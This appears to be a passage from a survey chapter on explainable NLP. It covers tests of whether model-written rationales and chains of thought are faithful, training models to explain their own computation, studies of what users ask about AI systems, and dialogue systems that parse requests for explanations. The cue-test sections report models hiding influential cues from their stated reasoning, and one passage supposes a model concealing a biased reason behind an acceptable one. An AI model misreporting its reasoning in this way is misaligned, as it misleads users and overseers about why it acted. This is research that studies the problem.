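Two classifiers that both label the comedy line positive will therefore get the same rationale, apart from random variation, even if one relied on "best" and the other on "unpredictable". The rationale may happen to describe one of them correctly, most likely when that classifier uses words much as people do.

Even telling the writer the label may add little, since Rajani and colleagues found that rationales were nearly identical whether or not the writer knew the answer. Giving the writer more information about the classifier could help. For example, Sun's thesis includes a method that uses highlighted parts of the input to guide the rationale, but errors in the highlights could then pass into the rationale.

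### Inserting a word and looking for it in the rationale

Atanasova and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require access to the model's internal computation:

1. Record the model's prediction for a text.
2. Find a word or short phrase that changes the prediction when inserted.
3. Check whether the rationale for the new prediction mentions the insertion.

In one example, a model compares a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It predicts that the description neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. When "a suit" becomes "a blue suit", the prediction changes to "contradiction", but the rationale is "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out the colour.

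The researchers applied the test to T5-base, an older language model that they had trained to write rationales for three datasets. In the setup with the most failures on each dataset, they found an unfaithful rationale for 37 to 59 percent of the texts. These figures depend on how thoroughly they searched for suitable insertions. The inserted word might also work indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text, although the researchers expect this to be rare.

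Their second test turns the rationale into a new input. In one example, a model's rationale for its prediction was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers tested whether "People are talking" implies "They are having a chat", the model predicted that it does. The stated reason therefore did not lead to the original prediction. On a dataset of commonsense questions, up to 40 percent of rationales failed this test. The test works only when a program can extract a suitable input from the rationale, which was possible for less than half of the texts in another dataset.

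The insertion test has a loophole, because a rationale that repeats the whole input always mentions the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count insertions that leave the prediction unchanged. Their measure is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the prediction and whether the rationale mentioned it:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ counts insertions that changed the prediction and appear in the rationale, and $b$ counts those that changed it but don't appear. Among insertions that did not change the prediction, $c$ counts those that appear in the rationale and $d$ counts those that don't. If 20 of 100 insertions change the prediction, and the rationales mention 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80, $\phi$ is 0.58. Rationales that mentioned all 100 insertions would pass the original test perfectly but show no correlation.

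Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models within a family gave more faithful rationales. Large models still failed in odd ways. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was 99.8 percent confident that a text left open whether a man was outdoors. After "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model was 93.8 percent confident that he was outdoors, but its rationale mentioned only that he was sweeping the ground.

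The correlation also depends on how often insertions matter. On one dataset, only 1.4 percent of them changed this model's prediction, so rationales that mentioned many words scored badly even if they included the important ones. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the more basic concern that tests comparing one output with another may measure only whether the outputs are consistent, since the model's actual reasoning is usually unknown.

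### Inserting a cue that points to an answer

Researchers test chains of thought in a similar way, but insert a cue that suggests a particular answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, first without a cue and then with cues pointing to a wrong option. If a model switched to the suggested option, Young counted the cue as influential and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Across 10,276 such switches, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 percent, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

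| Cue | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A second procedure, which accepted certain keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97 percent instead of 54, because it counted any mention of the professor, while the main judge looked for signs that the answer depended on the opinion.

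The wording of the cue probably matters too. Young reported a rate of 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent for the same model and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. All of these models are older than today's strongest ones, so the rates may not apply to current models.

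A chatbot user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the models' references to the cue. In a keyword search, Young found these references in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared chains of thought from cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. Setting aside the source each model gave for its answer, these chains were about 96 percent as similar to each other as chains that led to matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. For the other models, most of the text was compatible with either answer, so it could not explain why the model chose the one it did.

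### Whether leaving out a cue makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text can't include everything that affected a large network. In their own cue tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful, but in many settings, replacing those chains of thought with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers. The researchers also showed that a cue can affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it.

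This is good evidence that the text influenced the answer, which is causal faithfulness, but the cue test concerns explanatory faithfulness. A text that steers a model towards the professor's answer without mentioning the professor can still mislead the reader about why the model chose that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent for a Gemma model but stayed below 50 percent for two Llama models. Generating more chains hardly helped when the cue was in the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the model could mention the cue but often didn't.

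Most users get only one explanation, however. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. If $p = 0.13$, that chance is 89 percent over 16 attempts, but a single attempt omits the cue 87 percent of the time.

The omission is also hard to defend as the ordinary selectiveness Miller describes. In a cue test, the natural foil is the answer the model gave without the cue. The researcher changed only the cue between the two runs, so a good short explanation should keep that cause.

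### Training models to report what influenced them

If models often leave out important influences, training might teach them to mention those influences. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turned the insertion test into a reward. The reward was 1 if the model's explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The model answered before explaining, so the aim was an accurate report rather than text that influenced the answer.

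For opinions inserted into the prompt, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlation $\phi$ rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen3-8B. For random inserted words, it reached 0.54 and 0.40. When the models were trained only to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their answer, they learned to answer that question but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations, so detecting an influence and reporting it were separate skills.

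The improvement also carried over to new datasets, but only weakly to new kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions, and Qwen showed no similar effect. Cheah and colleagues also point out that the reward relied on records of which insertions mattered before training, which they didn't update as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old records.

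Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper first posted in November 2025, went further by training models to describe their internal computation. Other interpretability methods supplied the correct answers for three types of explanation:

- **Feature descriptions:** What kind of text activates a given direction in the model's internal vectors? Existing automated descriptions served as the correct answers.
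- **Activation patching:** What happens if an internal vector is replaced with one from another sentence? For example, a vector from "Rome is the capital of" might change the continuation of "Paris is the capital of" from France to Italy. The researchers made the replacement and recorded the result.
- **Input ablation:** Would the answer change without part of the prompt? The researchers added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and ran the model with and without them.

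They then trained a copy of the model to give these answers directly and, for comparison, trained other models to do the same. The first row below shows how closely the descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features matched existing descriptions, and the other rows show the percentage of fully correct explanations for Qwen3-8B.

| Explanation | Copy of the same model | Model from another family | Copy without this training |
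|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Input ablation | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computation, meaning they can learn to explain it better than other models can. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as it did, so the advantage doesn't require exactly the same model. The researchers think it depends on having similar internal vectors.

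These explanations make narrow claims that someone can check, such as "Without the hint, the answer would be C". But the training is limited by the accuracy of the methods that supply the answers, and automated feature descriptions contain errors. The copy explains the original model as it was before this training, so a model deployed after the training might no longer match its own explanations.

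### Flexibility and unwarranted trust

A written rationale can describe a missing detail, a relation between two words or a pattern across many reviews, all of which are hard to express as a list of word scores. Nejadgholi and colleagues note that a program can adapt rationales to the reader and refine them through dialogue. Li and colleagues add that a rationale can appear in the same conversation as the answer, while other interpretability results may need a special interface that non-experts find hard to use.

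Rationales can also contain real information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the behaviour of the models that wrote them.

Written rationales can mislead because a false one can be just as fluent as a true one. Word scores that highlight a comma at least look strange, whereas "Unpredictable comedies are funny" sounds sensible whatever the classifier did. Training on human-written explanations can make this worse, because the writers usually know nothing about how the model works. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI systems.

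The risk of an unfaithful rationale is greatest when people would reject the real reason. Siegel and colleagues point out that on their commonsense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably acceptable, so there is little pressure to conceal them. But if a classifier favoured reviews by men, a model that had learned to write acceptable reasons would be likely to mention the comedy instead of the reviewer's gender. Good results on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence that rationales are faithful in the cases where it matters most.

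More accurate rationales could increase this risk by giving people less reason to check them. Li and colleagues warn that better self-descriptions may lead people to overestimate how trustworthy a model is. They recommend that, in high-stakes settings, people always check such descriptions against experiments on the model.

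## Interviews and literature counts: what users ask and what research answers

The taxonomy's five questions came from a survey of methods, so they don't show what people want to know about a model. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing designers, watching people use AI systems and recording what they type. One of the most influential results is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, describe how they created it at IBM.

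### Building the question bank

Liao and colleagues also started from explanation methods, combining existing classifications and working out which type of question each method could answer. Four question types came from earlier work by Lim and Dey on software that responds to its surroundings: how the system works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make a different one, and what it would do if the input changed.

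The researchers added two more types. "How to be that" covers what change would produce a different prediction, and "how to still be this" is about what could change without affecting the prediction. Three further categories, on the training data, the output and the system's performance, brought the total to nine.

They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM who worked on products including chatbots, a medical decision aid and a supply-chain tool. Most interviewees listed questions that users of one product might ask before they saw cards with the prepared categories. This order let them raise questions the researchers hadn't foreseen.

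The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the prepared categories and 46 didn't. The researchers set aside 22 of the 46 because those questions made sense for only one product, such as a request for an article's summary. They grouped the other 24 into five new forms of question, including how the system will change over time, what a technical term means and what results other people got.

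Of the 170 user questions, 124 (73 percent) counted as covered because they fitted a category, but explanation methods can't necessarily answer all of them. Categories like "performance" are also broad.

### What designers heard from users

Questions about why a system made a particular prediction came up for every product, and interviewees often ranked them first. They said users tend to ask why after a surprising result, which fits Miller's view that such questions usually compare what happened with an alternative, called the foil. Existing methods often ignored the foil. One interviewee complained that LIME might give "boot cut" as the reason a garment wouldn't sell, without showing whether a skinny cut would do better. Several who worked with text found highlighted keywords inadequate, and one said the keywords couldn't explain why the system had made an error.

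The reason for a prediction mattered partly because it affected what users did next. If a supply-chain tool predicts a late delivery because of the weather, a manager can do little about it, but a phone call might be enough to fix a smaller problem.

Performance often came last, and designers hesitated to show accuracy figures, which may confuse lay users or not match their own experience of the system. Questions about changes to the input were also rare, with only three of the 170 belonging to "what if", "how to be that" or "how to still be this".

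Such answers were rare in commercial products at the time, so the low number doesn't show that people have little use for them. Liao and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that people start to want new kinds of explanation once they know about them. When the interviewees saw the cards, some thought of uses, such as letting supply-chain managers try out different scenarios.

The interviews also captured users' questions only secondhand, through designers, who may be more likely to remember questions that affect their own work. All 20 interviewees worked for one company, mostly on products that support important decisions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't a complete analysis of users' needs.

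### What people ask while using a system

Conversations with a chatbot gave different results. For *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) built a chatbot that discussed a model predicting who would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. Over two weeks, they collected 621 usable conversations containing 5,675 messages and sorted the questions by hand. The main types were as follows.

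| Type of question | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Why the model made a prediction | 73 |
| What if a detail were different | 72 |
| Facts about the data | 54 |
| Which features mattered | 31 |
| How to improve the chance of survival | 24 |
| The model itself, including its accuracy | 14 |
| Why two passengers got different predictions | 1 |
| What happened to similar passengers | 0 |

"What if" questions were as common here as "why" questions. One likely reason is that a chatbot makes it easy to ask "what if I travelled in the 1st class?" This chatbot could also answer such questions, and some users may have seen a demonstration of it. Most of the users came from the data science community, so they may not resemble the general public. Even the most common type of question appeared in only 12 percent of the conversations.

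Only one question compared two passengers, but people may still often have a foil in mind. Kuźba and Biecek counted "why is my chance so low?" as an ordinary "why" question, although it implies a comparison with a higher chance.

*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) used the question bank to study people at work. Twelve art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes each while they used an AI image-search tool for their own research. Nobody encouraged them to talk about explanations. Three researchers independently matched the historians' remarks to the bank's questions, then discussed each match until they agreed.

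The researchers had to add 11 questions and a new category for the user interface. The historians wanted to know which museum a picture came from, what a button did, who had made the system and whether it learned from their searches. Explaining a prediction would answer none of these questions. Some may be specific to image search, but users of a text classifier could also reasonably ask who is responsible for it.

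The researchers also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart. The same remark often fit both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They recommend that teams agree on definitions before using the bank.

### From questions to techniques

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a design procedure. A team collects users' questions and the reasons behind them, sorts and prioritises the questions, chooses techniques that can answer them, and then builds and revises a design. For the third step, the researchers wrote a guide that suggests techniques for each category of question, favouring those already available in software toolkits.

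A team tried the procedure on a system that predicts a patient's risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. Nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six how to reduce the risk, five about the training data and four about performance. Performance was therefore a priority here, although designers had ranked it low in the earlier interviews. The clinicians wanted to know, for example, which patients the system might work less well for, and none asked for standard performance measures.

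Choosing a suitable technique didn't guarantee a useful answer. To show how to reduce a patient's risk, the team used an algorithm that finds which features would lower the prediction most if they changed. Its first suggestions included past emergency visits, which nobody can change. One participant had warned, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The team then excluded unchangeable features from the suggestions and linked others to practical help, such as programmes for quitting smoking.

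### Matching the bank to the taxonomy

The table below compares the guide with the five methods that Feldhus and colleagues use for dialogue. It includes revisions from Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*. The last column applies the taxonomy's definitions to the guide's suggestions.

| Category | Example for the comedy line | What the guide suggests | Match among the five methods |
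|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why positive? | Important features, rules, or similar examples with the same prediction | Feature attribution, or a rationale if it is faithful |
| Why not | Why not negative? | Features behind the prediction, changes that would alter it, or typical examples of the other class | Feature attribution with a foil, or a counterfactual |
| How to be that | What change would make it negative? | The smallest changes that work | Counterfactual or adversarial example |
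| How to still be this | What could change and leave it positive? | Features or rules that secure the prediction | Feature attribution, in the form of Anchors |
| What if | What if it said "good" instead of "best"? | The prediction for the changed input | None needed, since running the edited text gives the answer |
| How overall | How does the classifier judge reviews? | Overall feature importance, rules or a decision tree | None |
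| Performance | How often is it wrong about comedies? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limitations | None, though an adversarial example shows one error |
| Data | Where did the training reviews come from? | Documentation of the dataset | None |
| Output | What can I use the result for? | Documentation of the system's scope and uses | None |

Four categories get no method. "How overall" calls for a global explanation, while performance, data and output need records and tests of the system.

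Influential examples have the opposite problem, because the method has no matching user question. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021) lists 43 questions from the bank, and none is about which training examples shaped a prediction. The guide does suggest showing similar examples, but a similar example may not have influenced the prediction.

People do ask about similar cases, though for other reasons. One participant in the hospital project wanted to know what had worked for patients with the same risk profile. That is a question about medicine, and records of past patients could answer it even if the model had never been trained on them.

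Rationales have no category of their own either, because the bank doesn't sort questions by the format of the answer.

The questions "why not" and "how to be that" can be hard to tell apart. Liao and Varshney suggest that people ask the first when a prediction surprises them and the second when they want to change the outcome, so an answer to the second should include only changes they can make. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly matches contrastive explanations to "why not" and counterfactuals to "how to be that".

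A user who wants to change a text model's prediction may need a rewording that keeps the meaning but corrects the error, for instance when a filter wrongly removes their harmless comment. Such an edit is neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial example.

### How much research addressed each question

Shen and Huang also estimated how much research on text models addressed each of the 43 questions. They collected 218 papers on explanation in natural language processing (NLP) from 2015 to 2020 by searching leading venues for words such as "explain" and adding related papers that these cited. They sorted the papers by the form of explanation they used. Each paper counted as one point, split equally among its forms, so a paper with both word scores and written explanations added half a point to each.

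| Form of explanation | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 43.99% |
| Tuples, trees or graphs of the reasoning | 10.15% |
| Concepts or word senses | 9.72% |
| Rules or grammars | 9.61% |
| Probing (testing what a model's internal vectors contain) | 7.79% |
| Free text | 7.09% |
| Training examples | 3.86% |
| Projections of internal vectors into fewer dimensions | 3.82% |
| Confidence scores | 1.18% |
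| Word clouds | 1.16% |
| Triggers (changes that alter the prediction) | 0.93% |
| Images | 0.70% |

The next step was to decide which forms could answer each question. If $F_q$ is the set of forms assigned to question $q$, and $w_f$ is the weight of form $f$, the question's score is

$$W_q = \sum_{f \in F_q} w_f$$

The question "Why/how is this instance given this prediction?" had five forms of explanation (feature attribution, graphs, rules, free text and training examples), whose weights add up to 74.70 percent. "Why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?" had only one, triggers, with a weight of 0.93 percent.

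The weakness of this method is that it counts a form in full if that form has ever answered a similar question. "What would the system predict if this instance feature changes?" scores 46.10 percent, but would score only 2.11 percent without feature attribution. As the "not bad" example showed, the score that feature attribution gives a word need not reveal what happens when someone changes the word.

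The assignments also produce some odd results. The question of why two instances received different predictions scores 75.62 percent, slightly more than the question of why one instance received its prediction, although scoring the words in each text separately doesn't explain why the predictions differ. Feature attribution is not counted as answering "P instead of Q", even though attribution methods can compare two classes directly. The scores are best read as a rough indication of where researchers worked, not as the share of papers that answer each question.

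Shen and Huang count 16 questions about what a system does not or cannot do, such as what data it isn't using, why it didn't make another prediction and how the input would have to change for it to do so. Only three of the 218 papers focused on counterfactual explanations, and they conclude that NLP research had largely neglected "the road not taken". They also describe all 16 questions as relevant to counterfactuals, which goes too far because a question about the limitations of the training data isn't about an alternative prediction.

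The number of questions in the bank is also weak evidence of demand, because the bank lists each question once, however often people ask it. Ten of the 43 questions belong to "what if", "how to be that" or "how to still be this", but users asked only three such questions in the original interviews, so at least seven of the ten must have come from the researchers' own list. The chatbot conversations are better evidence that people want answers to such questions.

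Documentation alone can answer another eight questions, such as where the data came from or what type of algorithm the system uses. None of the 12 forms addresses a further ten questions well, such as how best to use the output or whether the system performs well enough for a given purpose. Four of these ten are also among the 16 questions about what a system does not or cannot do.

Later papers give different totals for the bank. The 2021 guide lists 50 questions, Sipos and colleagues used 49, and Liao and Varshney mention more than 50. The bank's creators revised it in 2021, which probably explains part of the difference. Some entries also contain several wordings, such as how, what or why a system will change, so people can count them differently.

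A question can have a good answer even if only a small share of papers address it. A few good papers on counterfactuals could help users more than a hundred on word scores. Shen and Huang also point out that many NLP papers are meant for specialists, while the bank focuses on lay users. Probing, for instance, matches none of the bank's questions, perhaps because it mainly serves people who build models.

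### What has changed since 2020

In a more recent count, Calderon and Reichart used a language model to select and classify 2,009 papers published between 2015 and mid-2024. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found that more than 90 percent of the labels were correct.

Within NLP, the share of papers on feature attribution fell from about 45 percent in 2017 to about 30 percent in 2024. The share on natural language explanations, which include free text and selected passages, rose from about 10 to about 25 percent. The spread of large language models seems to be a major reason. In 2023 and 2024, 30.8 percent of the NLP papers that used these models were on natural language explanations, compared with 10.9 percent of those that didn't. In other fields, the figures were 48.7 and 6.2 percent.

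Counterfactuals grew much less, although language models have made it far easier to generate edited texts. Counterfactuals accounted for 4.3 percent of the recent NLP papers that used large language models and 3.4 percent of the others. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.93 percent for triggers, because the two studies define and count their categories differently. But counterfactuals remained a small field, and most of the growth was in written explanations. Calderon and Reichart call the rapid adoption of written explanations concerning because their faithfulness is especially hard to check.

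A method can also be popular because it is convenient. Calderon and Reichart attribute much of the use of SHAP and LIME outside NLP to well-documented software and familiarity, and they think many researchers choose these methods for the wrong reason. A count of papers can't distinguish these choices from a real need for word scores.

In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 15 specialists said that the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. All 15 had used SHAP or LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper's participant list shows ten people from industry and five from universities, though elsewhere the paper gives the split as nine and six.

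The interviewees reported that explanations that made sense to them could confuse clients, that some methods were too slow for real-time use, and that they had no agreed way to compare explanations. They also found that their usual methods became infeasible for large language models. Most of the projects they described were classification tasks, which suit SHAP and LIME, so applying these methods to generated text doesn't fully explain the dissatisfaction. The sample is small, however, and the researchers contacted 94 people to recruit it, so those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

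None of the methods that the interviewees named produces counterfactuals, adversarial examples or influential examples. But when asked what makes an explanation useful, one university researcher mentioned "pointing out data samples that influence wrong decisions", which is the purpose of influential examples. Influential examples may therefore answer a question that developers have but that is missing from a question bank built around the users of finished products.

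The bank is still in use. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used it as the main framework for choosing the questions that participants could ask, and *SimXAI* (2026) had participants answer set questions from several of its categories. Such experiments can test how well a system answers the questions researchers chose, but not whether people would have asked those questions themselves.

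In an open conversation, people choose their own words and may not know which explanations exist. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 24 of 26 practitioners wanted explanations without having to learn commands, and 17 wanted the system to decide which explanations to run. Such a system would have to infer from a general question, such as "why did you make this decision?", whether the person wanted word scores, a comparison with another class or something else.

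## Benchmarks: recognising which explanation a question calls for

Most dialogue systems choose an explanation by using a parser to translate the user's words into a short command. The command names an operation, which is an explanation or analysis the system can run, and supplies the details it needs, called slots. Researchers call this parsing step intent recognition and test it on benchmarks that pair questions with the commands the benchmark's builders consider correct.

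### One request from start to finish

The request "Top 3 important features for id 3!" comes from a benchmark that Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) present in *CoXQL*. Suppose the comedy line is review 3 in the system's dataset. A system would then handle the request in four steps:

1. The parser writes the command `filter id 3 and nlpattribute topk 3 default`. Here `filter id 3` selects the review, `nlpattribute` asks for feature attribution, `topk 3` limits the answer to three words, and `default` means the system's standard attribution method, because the user didn't name one.
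2. The system retrieves the review, runs the classifier and computes a score for every word.
3. It keeps the three words with the highest scores.
4. It inserts them into a prepared sentence, such as "… are most important for the positive label."

If the user then types "How would you flip it?", the parser has to resolve "it" to the prediction for review 3. The new command is `filter id 3 and cfe`, where `cfe` stands for counterfactual explanation.

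A chatbot could write an answer directly, but it might invent the scores. Fixed operations and prepared sentences prevent that, but they don't make the scores faithful to the classifier.

### Matching a question to a stored one

Older systems compare the user's question with a list of stored questions and answer with the method attached to the closest match. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, built such a system from the XAI Question Bank, in which they counted 73 questions. They had GPT-3 paraphrase each question, asked people to rate how close the paraphrases were to the originals, and kept those rated close.

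The system replaces names such as "Occupation" with placeholders, converts the question into a vector, and uses a small neural network to match it to a stored question. If the network's confidence is below 0.5, the system prompts the user to rephrase. Each stored question has its own source of answers. For example, "Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q?" leads to a search for a counterfactual. Fifty of the 73 questions need no explanation method, since documentation, outside knowledge or another run of the model is enough to answer them.

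The network picked the right group of questions 72 percent of the time overall and 85 percent of the time for questions that need an explanation method. Those questions were easier in one respect, because the network chose from 14 groups instead of 52. The test questions were paraphrases written by GPT-3 rather than questions from users.

Nguyen and colleagues left out conversation memory, so every question must contain everything needed to answer it. Matching has another weakness when a system copies the whole command from the closest stored question, as later benchmarks do for comparison. "Top 3 features for id 3" and "Top 5 features for id 8" are nearly the same sentence, but copying the command from one to the other gets both numbers wrong.

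### TalkToModel: a language for explanations

TalkToModel generates a new command for each question instead of retrieving one. Slack, Krishna and colleagues designed it for models that classify rows of a table, such as records of patients or loan applicants (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022). Its commands follow a grammar, a set of rules for combining operations and slots. A user can therefore ask about the predictions for everyone over 30, and how those predictions would change if each person's body mass index rose by ten.

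To train the parser, the researchers wrote 687 templates and filled them with the names and values in each dataset, which typically produced 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands. As the parser generates a command, guided decoding gives zero probability to any token the grammar doesn't allow, so every command can run, though it may be the wrong one.

For the test, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowd workers to reword them. They scored the parser by exact match, which counts a command as correct only if every part matches the reference. The best parser, a fine-tuned T5 language model, scored as follows.

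| Dataset | All questions | Combinations of operations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| Reoffending | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Matching to the nearest stored question scored between 8.4 and 21.9 percent overall and zero on new combinations, which it can't produce.

In one study, 45 healthcare workers answered set questions about the diabetes model using TalkToModel and a conventional dashboard. Of the questions they completed, they got 91.8 percent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 percent with the dashboard. TalkToModel has operations that directly answer these questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. The study is good evidence that conversation makes results easier to find, but it didn't test whether people can tell which result they need.

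TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method for the user. It runs Kernel SHAP and four versions of LIME, adds small random changes to the features that each ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top features affect the prediction most. The chosen explanations did better than any single method on nearly all of the researchers' faithfulness tests. But those tests also changed the top-ranked features and measured the effect, so they favoured explanations chosen this way. The selection also commits the user to one definition of importance, which they aren't told about.

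### InterroLang and LLMCheckup: explaining text models

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to text. The system, InterroLang, explains three classifiers. One detects hate speech, one answers yes-or-no questions, and one labels what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as asking or informing. The parser adds small trainable modules called adapters to BERT. One set of adapters recognises the operation and another finds the slots.

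The researchers tested the parser on questions from participants in their user studies, where people also rated explanations and tried to predict the classifiers' outputs. Its exact match score was 79.33 percent for the yes-or-no model, 84.25 percent for hate speech and 83.94 percent for conversation labels. GPT-Neo, a language model about 25 times larger, scored between 67 and 73 percent when given 20 examples in its prompt.

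Surprisingly, the BERT parser did worse on questions the researchers had written, scoring 72.55 percent. One possible reason is that InterroLang's interface offers ready-made questions for users to edit, so many participants may have stayed close to wordings the parser already handled well.

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses a single language model to recognise requests, perform the task and explain its own answers. It introduced multi-prompt parsing, in which the model first chooses an operation from a simplified list of every operation. The model then fills in the details using a second prompt, which contains a few examples for that operation. Code removes any review number that the user didn't mention.

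On 119 questions, matching each question to the nearest stored question scored 42.24 percent. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 67.23 percent with guided decoding and 88.24 percent with multi-prompt parsing, which shows the model all its options. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.87 percent with multi-prompt parsing, so the choice of method mattered more than the tenfold difference in size.

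None of the three systems provides all five kinds of explanation in the taxonomy.

| Kind of explanation | TalkToModel | InterroLang | LLMCheckup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | LIME or Kernel SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Four methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients |
| Adversarial example | None | Word substitutions | None |
| Influential examples | None | Similar texts instead | Similar texts instead |
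| Counterfactual | Changes to table values | Polyjuice | Written by the model itself |
| Rationale | None | Written by a separate model | Written by the model itself |

### Follow-up questions that change the details

The five questions in the taxonomy are mostly useful for starting a conversation. In their Mediator proposal, Feldhus and colleagues describe four kinds of follow-up that require more than choosing one of these questions. They took the first three in the table below from earlier work by Weld and Bansal and added the fourth, which is mainly for developers. The examples here apply their categories to film reviews.

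| Follow-up | Example | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the input | What if we removed "unpredictable"? | Change the text and run the classifier again |
| Narrower scope | Which word matters most in the second sentence? | Keep the method but look at only part of the text |
| Different foil | Which words matter for "negative" instead of "positive"? | Keep the method but explain another class or comparison |
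| Different explanation source | Could you show LIME instead of Shapley values? | Keep the question but change the method |

A request for a narrower scope could concern word scores or adversarial examples, so the system has to keep track of which explanation the user is looking at. Edits to the input may not require an explanation method, but they can require skill with language. For example, a person or system must rewrite the sentence before anyone can answer "What if the sentence was in passive voice?"

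A parser can express only the details that its commands have slots for. TalkToModel's commands for attribution and counterfactuals both have a slot for the class, so a user can ask about a different class. CoXQL's attribution command has slots for the number of words and the method, so a user can switch from LIME to Integrated Gradients. It has no slot for part of a text or for a foil, so a user who asks "Why football rather than rugby?" would get the words that matter for football in general, even if those words support rugby equally.

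### Keeping track of the conversation

People rarely repeat a review's number in every message. They say "this sample" or "it", or leave the reference out, as in "Now show me the wrong ones." To handle this, TalkToModel has one operation that finds the last group of data the user selected and another that finds the last analysis. If the last selection referred to an earlier one, the system keeps going back until it reaches an actual group, such as patients over 30. InterroLang stores earlier operations and review numbers, and replaces "this sample" with the most recent number.

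InterroLang asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous because several operations get high scores, or when the operation is clear but an essential detail is missing, such as which review the counterfactual should be for. If the missing detail has a default value, the system uses that instead of asking.

Defaults save time but hide choices from the user. For example, someone who asks for important words without naming a method gets Integrated Gradients. The lack of a foil, the alternative the user wants the prediction compared with, is a more serious omission. InterroLang's command for a single text has no slot for one, so the rule about missing details would never lead the system to ask "Rather than what?"

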